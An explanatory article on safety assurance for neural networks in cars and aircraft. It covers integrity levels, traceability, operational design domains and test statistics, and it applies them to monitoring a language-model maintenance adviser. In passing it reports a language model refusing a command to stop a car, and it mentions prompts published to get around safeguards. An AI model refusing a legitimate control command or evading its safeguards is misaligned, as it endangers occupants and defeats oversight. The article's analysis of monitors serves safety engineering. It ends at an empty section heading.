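# Safety assurance of neural networks in cars and aircraft, and what it teaches about monitoring language models

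## Background: safety engineering, neural networks and language models

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a product will not expose people to unacceptable risk, both before and during its use. Makers of cars and aircraft have applied it to software for decades, under published standards. For about ten years they have also had to apply it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a person. Most of these are perception networks, which turn sensor data, such as a camera image, into labels, boxes or positions. They are used, for example, to mark the pedestrians in front of a car or find the edges of a runway.

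Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents, produce text instead. The companies that deploy them now do many of the same tasks, such as listing what could go wrong, testing the model before release and running other programs alongside it to catch bad output. But engineers developed the methods used in cars and aircraft mainly for networks that interpret images, so anyone who wants to borrow those methods has to find out which of them still work when the output is text.

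### Tracing requirements to code and tests

The software in a brake controller or a flight computer is written from a list of requirements. To produce the list, analysts first identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm. From each hazard they derive requirements for the system, then for its software, then requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Each step is recorded, so an auditor can follow any line of code back to the requirement behind it, or any requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this traceability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the rule for aircraft, which requires developers to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements, show by testing that it meets each one, and examine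 what happens when equipment fails or sensor data degrade.

Engineers can use the record to find requirements that no code implements, and code that no requirement calls for and nobody has analysed. Testers look for this extra code by measuring structural coverage, which means recording which parts of the program run during the tests they wrote from the requirements. If a branch never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

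How much of this work a team must do depends on the integrity level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. Higher levels require stronger safety evidence. Cars have ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems first published in 2011. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains how its "automotive safety integrity level", or ASIL, combines how severe the harm from a hazard could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well a driver could still control it. The standard sorts severity into classes 1 to 3, exposure into 1 to 4 and controllability into 1 to 3, where 3 means that few drivers could prevent the harm. It gives the resulting level in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality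 management. Loss of braking on a motorway can kill (severity 3), arises in a situation drivers are in all the time (exposure 4) and leaves the driver little to do (controllability 3), so it is rated D. An equally deadly and uncontrollable failure that mattered only in a very rare situation (exposure 1) would be rated A.

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard whose European equivalent is ED-12C. It uses development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A down to E. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs DAL A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only DAL C on many small general-aviation aircraft, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment.

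The required tests depend on the grade. At DAL C, they must execute every statement in the program. At DAL B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At DAL A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code releases a brake only if the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is low. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. The number of tests is manageable because a person wrote the decision and kept it small.

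### What training does to the chain

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. In supervised learning, the usual way to train a perception network, developers supply many inputs with the right answers attached, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the given ones. People write the training program and the short piece of code that runs the finished network, and they can set requirements for both, as for any other software. But the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the weights, and a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" does not correspond to any line of code or any identifiable group of weights.

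There is also a problem at the upper end of the chain, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like. Developers train a network for this reason, and the training data serve as the specification, including any gaps and accidents in what was collected.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, describes how machine learning departs from the assumptions of existing standards. Those standards assume that engineers work from knowledge, expressed in requirements and models, while machine learning works from data. They also assume that people make a design for others to read and audit, but people cannot directly understand the design of a complex trained model. Finally, they assume that source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design that training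 produces does not trace to any functional need.

Code review and coverage, which would normally expose a bad design, are much less effective for neural networks. Borg and colleagues point out that a network may contain hundreds of millions of weights, which no reviewer can inspect as though they were source code. Coverage fails because a typical image network runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test image can execute practically every statement in the program. A tester can therefore meet the DAL C coverage target with one image and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle others.

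Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) analysed the airborne standards and found some fundamental incompatibilities between traditional design assurance and machine learning. They noted that the standards were finished before the recent rise of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a more moderate view. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of machine learning systems "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from level to level. The agency keeps requirements but also asks for evidence about the data and the learning process, because it holds that nobody can judge a model's behaviour apart from them.

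### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a programming error or a flipped bit in memory. A perception network can cause harm without any malfunction. For example, it can miss a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun, even though every chip works and the code runs as intended, because the network isn't good enough at recognizing pedestrians in that scene.

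Car engineers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", which was published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and in full in 2022. It covers hazards caused by insufficiencies in the function itself or by reasonably foreseeable misuse. An insufficiency does harm only under a triggering condition, such as the low sun. Engineers using the standard therefore classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. When they know that a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the function or restrict its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which they have designed and assessed it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with, because engineers have to search for them on the road and in simulation, then argue that few enough remain. Traceability doesn't help with that argument, because no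 requirement exists for a scenario nobody has thought of.

This reasoning predates the standard. Borg and colleagues describe an earlier paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, which starts from the fact that a driver-assistance system needs a model of its surroundings. Every model simplifies, so some insufficiency is certain. Once engineers accept this, they can stop trying to perfect the model and add other measures that meet the safety goal despite its insufficiencies. Much the same is true when a language model gives someone dangerous medical advice, because in most such cases no component has failed and there is no bug to find.

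### From the Swedish workshops to the 2026 drafts

Some of the first systematic evidence of how the car industry viewed safety assurance for neural networks came from SMILE, a Swedish project. The research institute RISE held six workshops with Volvo's car and truck makers and two engineering firms, which Borg and colleagues reported in December 2018. The participants used the example of a network that detects animals in camera images. If the network misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if it reports one that isn't there, the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. The participants wanted both errors to stay rare in dusk, rain and sun glare, but had no agreed way to specify how rare or to verify it.

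They also went through ISO 26262 and asked whether a misclassification counts as a hardware failure, so that the standard's numerical targets for hardware apply. The standard demands complete test coverage, and they asked what that would mean for a network. They also asked which measure of accuracy belongs in a requirement. Alongside the workshops, the project reviewed 64 papers on verifying systems that learn. Publications peaked in two periods, from 2002 to 2007, when most concerned adaptive flight controllers, and from 2013 to 2016, when most concerned cars. This suggested that car makers could learn from aerospace. None of the solutions in those papers dealt with how to specify requirements, which is the first step in the chain.

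A survey of 49 practitioners, mostly from the automotive and aerospace industries, accompanied the review. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify machine learning in safety-critical products. The project recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the figure reflects their impressions more than the industry's actual readiness. As one aerospace manager said, "If the classifier is wrong, then it becomes a hazard", and the system has to be ready for it.

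Workshop participants proposed a "safety cage", in which a supervisor would check whether each input to the network resembled the training data. If it did not, control would pass to a "safe track" without machine learning, which engineers could assure in the traditional way. Heckemann and colleagues had earlier argued that such a cage could also split the integrity level. The complex driving function would need only ordinary quality management, while the comparatively simple cage would carry the strict ASIL.

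Borg and colleagues did not expect small amendments to ISO 26262 to be enough, and thought that new standards would probably have to bridge the gap. In December 2024, ISO published one such standard, ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence. According to ISO (2024), it addresses risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI elements, so it covers concerns from both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it for revision.

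Aviation was working on the same problem at the time, and more of its work has been public. EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. In March 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean published a report on design assurance for neural networks. Their account of a follow-up project describes a W-shaped development process as an important result of that report. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds a middle stretch for preparing data, training the model and checking what it has learned. The joint committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, April 2021), compares existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems with the way developers typically build machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would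 need.

EASA meanwhile issued guidance in a series of concept papers, organised by how much a person hands over to the machine. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems act on their own decisions while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The first paper, which EASA dates to December 2021, covered Level 1, and Issue 02 added Level 2 in March 2024. Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026, adds Level 3. EASA (2026) announced that it also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

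A concept paper is only guidance, and EASA took its first step towards regulation on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without being given answers. The proposal does not currently cover language models, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency plans to extend the framework later to other techniques, including generative AI. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

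The joint committee's main standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also late. The committee wants regulators to accept it as a recognised way of showing compliance. An older version of EUROCAE's page for the committee gave the end of 2025 as the target for publication. The August 2025 presentation gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report gave the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. SAE's first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments, which helps explain the delay.

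The committee deliberately kept the scope of its first standard narrow. After seven years of work, the 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to DAL C. A function whose failure could bring down an airliner needs DAL A, so developers could not use the first issue to justify a neural network for such a function.

### How a language model writes

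A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a response it repeats one step. The network takes all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

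pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a lower temperature favours the leader. The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response, or when it reaches a length limit.

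The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on every token before it. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the response, and the same prompt can give an acceptable answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. For most prompts, nobody can single out one of them as the right answer.

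Language models are also trained differently. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. They then train it further on example responses and, commonly, by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or other programs rate highly. SAE and EUROCAE have deferred reinforcement learning to a second issue of their standard, so the first issue would usually not cover a language model, even one with a modest job on an aircraft.

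### Runtime monitors and their access to the model

A runtime monitor is a component that watches another component while it operates and raises an alarm when that component's output should not be trusted. The supervisor in the Swedish safety cage is one example. Many monitors compute a score for how suspicious the current case looks and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores a monitor can compute depend on how much of the model it can access.

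A white-box monitor has access to the model's internal activations, the numbers that the layers pass to one another. For a perception network, it might compare the activations for the current image with those recorded for the training images. A language model produces a new set of activations at every token. A grey-box monitor has access only to the output probabilities. The simplest version raises an alarm when the highest probability is low, on the assumption that a low value means the answer is less reliable. However, in the toy example the same scores gave the leading token a probability of 0.67 at one temperature and 0.87 at another, so a threshold that suits one temperature may be wrong for the other. A black-box monitor has access only to the model's input and output. For language models, the common kind is the guard model, a classifier, often itself a language model, trained to label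 prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

Access to a model's activations depends partly on commercial arrangements. The company that built the model can read them, but a customer who rents it over the internet normally receives text, perhaps with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and has to build a monitor from that.

The argument for the safety cage was that it was much simpler than the network inside it, so engineers could assure it by tracing requirements to code and code to tests. A guard model cannot be assured this way because it is also a trained network, often a large one, and its weights cannot be traced to requirements.

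## Stating the hazards and the conditions of use

### From the function to the network

Hazard analysis begins with the function, meaning what the system does for the people who use it. For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians on city streets, analysts ask how this function could harm someone. They describe the answers as states of the whole car, such as failing to brake for a person in its path or braking hard when nobody is there. A missed detection is not by itself a hazard in this sense, because it harms nobody if a radar detects the same person or the car is standing still. For this reason, ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), leaves hazard analysis out of its scope and assigns it to whole-vehicle engineering.

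The analysts then rate each hazard on the three scales of ISO 26262. Suppose the car drives itself and its occupant may read a book. Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h can kill, so severity is 3. People often cross in front of cars in a city, so exposure is 4. The occupant is not watching and the pedestrian has little time to get out of the way, so controllability is 3. The ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

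Now suppose the same network, making the same mistakes, only backs up a driver who is watching the road. Severity and exposure stay the same, but most drivers would brake by themselves. If the analysts can show that at least 90% would do so in time, the controllability rating drops to 2 and the grade to ASIL C. If they can show 99%, the rating drops to 1 and the grade to ASIL B.

These grades apply to malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers cases where a network works as trained but still fails to detect a person. It has no grades, and engineers instead set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions per hour of driving.

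From the hazard, engineers work down to what the network has to deliver. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If half a second passes between the camera image and the first braking, and the brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s² on a dry road, it stops within

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 metres.

Suppose the network can first make out a pedestrian at 25 metres. The car covers the 6 metres in between in about 0.43 seconds, during which a camera running at ten images a second takes about four. The network therefore has to find the pedestrian in at least one of them. If it missed one image in ten, and the misses were independent, it would miss all four once in 10,000 times. But the misses are not independent, because a low sun that hides the person in the first image will probably hide them in the next three.

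If rain reduces braking to 5 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres to stop. This is more than the network's 25-metre range, so even perfect detection would come too late. The engineers can extend the range, slow the car down or switch the function off in rain.

### The operational design domain

Engineers record such decisions in the operational design domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapted a table format for it from a car standard, ISO 34503. Each row describes a condition and marks it as included or excluded. The conditions cover fixed scenery, the environment and moving elements, including the vehicle itself. For the part of the system that contains the network, Werner and colleagues add a group for the influence of other components, and columns for how the values are distributed and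 which sensor supplies them. A table for the braking function might begin like this:

| Group | Condition | Status | Values | Expected distribution | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Included | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less | Mostly two lanes | Map |
| Environment | Rainfall | Included | 0 to 5 mm per hour | Dry for 90% of driving time | Rain sensor |
| Environment | Low sun | Excluded | Less than 10° above the horizon, in the camera's view | None | Clock, map and compass |
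| Moving elements | Own speed | Included | Up to 50 km/h when dry, up to 40 km/h in rain | Mostly 20 to 50 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Other components | Blur from vibration | Included | Up to 2 pixels | Mostly below 1 pixel | Camera |

The range in one row can depend on another row. Here, the allowed speed depends on rain. At 40 km/h the car stops within about 18 metres on the wet road, so the network's detection range is enough. The system has to work under every combination of included conditions, and it must be off under any excluded condition. Anything missing from the table counts as irrelevant. If umbrellas are not listed, the team is assuming that an umbrella does not affect detection, and has to check this.

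The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the whole system is designed to operate. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA calls those conditions the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" for the conditions of the component that contains the trained model. Developers must trace the parameters of the component's domain back to those of the system's domain wherever they correspond. The component's ranges can be narrower if the model performs well enough in only part of the system's domain, and they are occasionally wider because training on a wider range can improve performance.

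This chain partly replaces the traceability of ordinary software. An assessor cannot trace an output through the weights to a requirement, but can check that the input lay inside the declared conditions, that the developers collected data across those conditions, and that the network performed as required under them. Under EASA's approach, an output is acceptable evidence because the network produced it inside a domain where the developers have demonstrated a level of performance.

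That is a weaker assurance than a trace through code, because it concerns rates. If the network finds 99.9% of pedestrians inside the domain, nobody can tell from the domain alone whether it will miss the pedestrian in a particular image. The rate also holds only while the inputs in service follow the same distribution as the data used to estimate it. Werner and colleagues added the distribution column for this reason.

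### How the domain determines the data

EASA's W-shaped process puts these steps in order. Developers start with the requirements for the system and use them to derive requirements for the AI component, including its domain and the quality of its data. They collect, label and prepare the data, choose a type of model and a training method, train the model and check it on held-out data. This is the middle peak of the W. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) covers this step in more detail. After the conversion, they check that the model still behaves the same, integrate it with the sensors and verify that the system meets the original requirements. Developers often have to return to earlier steps. If the model does badly in fog, for example, they can collect more images of fog or remove fog from the domain.

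The domain therefore serves as a list of the data to collect. As one check for completeness, EASA suggests dividing each condition into bands and counting the examples in every combination of bands. With six conditions and five bands each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and 20 images of each would take 312,500 images. With ten conditions there are almost 10 million combinations, which no developer could fill. EASA asks that the model's performance evaluation cover all pairs of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, and a single image covers 45 of them, one from each pair.

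When a combination has no examples, developers can collect more, alter existing images or generate synthetic ones. But the count only covers conditions that somebody thought to list. EASA notes that nobody can specify every background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive work by experts.

Car makers have had less guidance on linking data sets to the operational design domain (ODD). Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* argues that safety standards focus on conventional software and neglect both the quality of data sets and their connection to the ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this with a life cycle for data sets, from safety analysis through design and verification to maintenance.

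### Hazards of a maintenance adviser

We can try the same steps on a language model. Suppose an airline lets technicians ask the model questions in plain words while they work on one type of aircraft. The model receives each question with passages from the approved manual and replies with maintenance steps and limits. The technician does the work, and an authorised colleague releases the aircraft to service. EASA would class this system as Level 1, since people make every decision and carry out every action.

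Analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe control actions. If they looked only for failed components, they would miss most of the adviser's hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of STPA in an annex. Analysts draw a diagram showing who controls what, and on what information. Here the technician controls the state of the aircraft, and the adviser supplies some of the information. For each action, the analysts ask what happens if it is missing, occurs when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops too soon or lasts too long. For example, a technician should release hydraulic pressure before opening a line. Even an answer in which every sentence is true could lead the technician to skip this action or do it too late, and fluid at around 200 bar can then cause severe injuries.

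*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) analyses language models that control cars and treats four kinds of failure as relevant to hazards: the model refuses a command, responds too late, chooses the wrong kind of manoeuvre, or acts on speech that the software has badly garbled. The first three match STPA's questions about missing, late and wrong actions.

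For the maintenance adviser, the analysis might produce this list:

| Hazard | Output that can cause it | What a monitor would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies with a bolt that is too loose or too tight | The right torque figure with the wrong unit, or the figure for another variant | A mismatch between a value in the answer and the manual entry for this aircraft |
| The aircraft flies with a step left undone, such as fitting a locking wire | A fluent procedure without that step | The absence of something the approved procedure contains |
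| A technician opens a system that is still under pressure | Correct steps in the wrong order, or a warning placed after the step it concerns | A difference in order between the answer and the manual |
| The aircraft flies with damage beyond the permitted limit | Agreement with the technician's guess that a dent is acceptable | A verdict without a measurement or a limit to support it |
| A technician follows an obsolete or invented procedure | A confident reference to a task number that the manual does not contain | A reference missing from the current index |

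Most of these outputs look harmless. If an output gives a torque as 25 inch-pounds instead of 25 newton-metres (about 221 inch-pounds), the technician will tighten the bolt to roughly a ninth of the proper value. The text contains nothing that a guard model for dangerous content is built to flag. To catch the error, a monitor needs the manual and the aircraft's configuration. A missing step is even harder to catch, because the monitor has to detect something that is not in the text.

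Rating these hazards also takes some improvisation, because the ISO 26262 scales were made for road traffic and Issue 02 listed maintenance among the areas of aviation without guidance on the initial safety assessment. EASA planned to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for those areas. Analysts can start from its definition of a critical maintenance task, which covers work on an aircraft, engine or propeller in which an error "could directly endanger the flight safety". A wrong torque on the hinge of a control surface could meet that definition, while the same error on a reading lamp probably would not. A monitor that treats both errors alike will be too lax for the hinge or too strict for the lamp.

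The rating also depends on what technicians do with the answers. EASA told the September 2026 conference that a tool may need no qualification, meaning no formal evidence that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the evidence for the tool should match the risk. As long as technicians look up every value in the manual, the adviser is little more than a search aid. If they stop because the answers have been right for months, the aircraft's safety then depends on the model, even though the software and its paperwork are the same.

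### Why prompts resist a domain

The airline can write part of the adviser's domain in the usual table, such as one aircraft type, the current revision of the manual, certain chapters, English as the language, and licensed technicians as the users. Ordinary software can check most of these conditions before a question reaches the model, but they describe the circumstances of the question and not its content. Prompts have no scale on which engineers can mark a limit, as they can for rainfall. EASA considers the limits of a domain relatively simple to monitor when inputs are a few categories or numbers, and much more complicated when they are images or natural language.

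Dividing the domain into bands doesn't work well either. Developers could sort questions by topic, length or spelling, but "Can I reuse this seal?" and "Can I reuse this seal if I turn it over?" would fall in the same group even though they might need opposite answers. The meaning of either question can also depend on what the technician wrote ten messages earlier. A question inside the domain can also get an answer outside it, such as when a model asked about one aircraft replies with a limit for another. An image network with ten classes can only output one of those ten, but a language model's outputs aren't restricted to a fixed list, so it needs stated conditions for its outputs as well as its inputs.

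Whether an output is harmful depends on the reader and the task. Many aircraft fire extinguishers contain a small explosive cartridge, and a technician replacing the cartridge needs exact instructions for handling it. A guard model trained on public conversations might block those instructions, because advice on explosives would be dangerous for many other readers. Blocking them could endanger the technician. The airline could include the user's role in the guard model's input, but the guard's decision would then depend on whether that information is true.

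The adviser also uses a model that was not built for this function. EASA expects a developer who buys a ready-made model to analyse and deactivate the functions the product doesn't use. This is hardly possible with a language model, because the same weights produce torque sequences, poems and advice about other aircraft. The developer can instruct the model to stay on the subject and can block answers that stray, but this doesn't remove the model's other abilities.

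The supplier trained the model on text from across the web before the airline had described its function, so the domain did not determine the training data either. Under EASA's guidance for bought-in models, the domain still governs the test data, but evidence about training has to come largely from the supplier's documentation. Feakins and colleagues see this as a break with the practice of controlling a safety-critical model from data collection to testing. More training on maintenance questions would bring the model closer to its function, but they cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that further training on seemingly harmless data can have unintended effects. The airline would have to retest the model, including behaviour it had not meant to change.

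### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to any kind of AI, so a car maker can use it for a language model. It addresses this sort of unwanted behaviour partly under value alignment, which means that a system's behaviour is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Feakins and colleagues list the standard's five methods and match each to a practice in developing language models.

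Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour, for example by pressing the maintenance adviser to approve a dent that nobody has measured. An ethical framework is a structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable, including to the people who bear its risks. Value specification means writing down how the system should behave. Developers of language models usually do this in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's text. For example, the prompt might say "give no limit without a reference to the manual".

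The other two methods produce numbers. In reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Robustness testing measures how well performance on a defined task holds up when the inputs vary, for example when technicians misspell part names.

Feakins and colleagues consider the standard's treatment of value alignment too thin. It gives the topic only a few short sections, although many AI researchers regard it as central to safety and researchers disagree about what the term means. A car maker that rents a model can seldom use reward modelling, because it is expensive and the supplier normally does it. The car maker can write a system prompt, but nobody has shown that system prompts are reliable enough in safety-critical settings. Feakins and colleagues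 repeat other writers' comparison with a fox guarding the henhouse, since the model that might misbehave also has to interpret the prompt.

They also tried to build a safety argument from the standard's methods. They chose one hazardous event, delayed steering in a car that takes spoken commands, which could happen because the model is misaligned or responds too slowly. They could not complete the branch on misalignment, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. The problem can occur in practice, since a model refused a request to stop in their trial of such a command system.

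This is a fair criticism of the standard's methods, but a longer treatment of values would help little with most of the maintenance adviser's hazards. The manual gives the correct torque, the order of the steps and the valid task numbers, so an assessor can check an answer against it without a theory of human values. The dent is an exception, because the technician wants to finish the job and the airline wants a measurement. A model that follows the "expected human intent" could agree with either, so the airline has to specify whose intent counts.

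Feakins and colleagues also leave open whether hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false, is a failure of alignment or a technical fault. The answer affects which part of the standard a team would use, but a monitor for invented task numbers would check each number against the index either way.

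## Testing and verifying a network before it is used

An acceptance criterion, such as one missed pedestrian in a thousand or one harmful response in a million, is useful only if someone can check that the network meets it. Before release, developers can run the network on many cases and count the failures, or try to prove mathematically that a certain failure cannot happen. Testing works for any network but becomes impractical when the allowed failure rate is very low. A proof can rule out a failure, but only if someone can write the requirement as a formula and the network is small enough to analyse.

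### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a network fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask for 95% confidence, which means that a network with a failure rate of p or more would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

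For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The number of failure-free trials is therefore

n ≈ 3 / p.

To support the claim that a network finds 99.9% of pedestrians, testers need to show it about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. Each must be a different person, because misses in successive images of one person are not independent. If the claim must hold for each of the 1,125 paired conditions in the earlier example, and each image covers 45 of them, testers need at least 1,125 × 3,000 / 45 = 75,000 images.

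Good networks can also fail this test. A network whose true failure rate is a tenth of p has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials. With one failure, testers need about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim, and with two they need about 6.3/p.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the rate to within 20%, the company would have to keep driving until there had been 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.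 Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe with respect to deaths.

The limit in aviation is much lower, at about one occurrence of each catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours under guidance for large passenger aircraft. By the formula, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate such rates from the failure rates of the parts. If two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only for random hardware faults, because two copies of a program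 make the same mistake on the same input. For software, DO-178C therefore relies on traceability and coverage and assigns no failure rate. Traceability and coverage are weaker evidence for neural networks, and a second network may well miss the same backlit pedestrian as the first, so developers have to depend more on counting failures.

Now suppose a company allows its language model one harmful response in a million. It needs 3 million test responses, none of them harmful. At 500 tokens each, they come to 1.5 billion tokens, which would cost $15,000 to generate at $10 per million. But if a person needs two minutes to read each response, reading them all takes 100,000 hours, or more than 50 working years, so the company will normally use another model as the judge.

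If the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the chance of a visible failure in each trial is p/2, and the company needs 3 / (p/2) = 6 million responses without an alarm. In general, if the judge catches a share r of harmful responses, called its recall, the company needs 3/(p × r) responses. The company also has to know r, which it can only measure on responses that people have already identified as harmful. If the judge never recognises one type of harm, such as a missing maintenance step, the company cannot find out how often it occurs, however many trials it runs.

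### What the road record shows

Driverless cars have now covered almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
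|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The death counts in the statistics regardless of who was to blame. Even if it were the only one, the data would show only that the rate is below 4.7 / 271.3 million, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. This limit is higher than the national rate of 1.09, although the national rate includes motorways and is not a close match for city streets. At 220.6 million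 miles, Waymo gave no separate result for fatal crashes because it had too few miles for a statistically significant one.

An independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), found a similar benefit in a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS is a research institute funded by US insurers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers had to decide which crashes to count. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads, which involved several companies. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate crash rates for its competitors.

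Waymo collected these miles in service on public roads, so they could not have justified its first driverless trip. The company says that it uses other tests and a structured safety argument to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and that the crash data confirm the judgement afterwards. The data also combine many versions of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". After a significant update, the old miles are strong evidence only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The same applies to a language model after more training or a new system prompt. The way people use it can also change overnight, for example when someone publishes a prompt that gets around its safeguards.

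### A proof about collision avoidance

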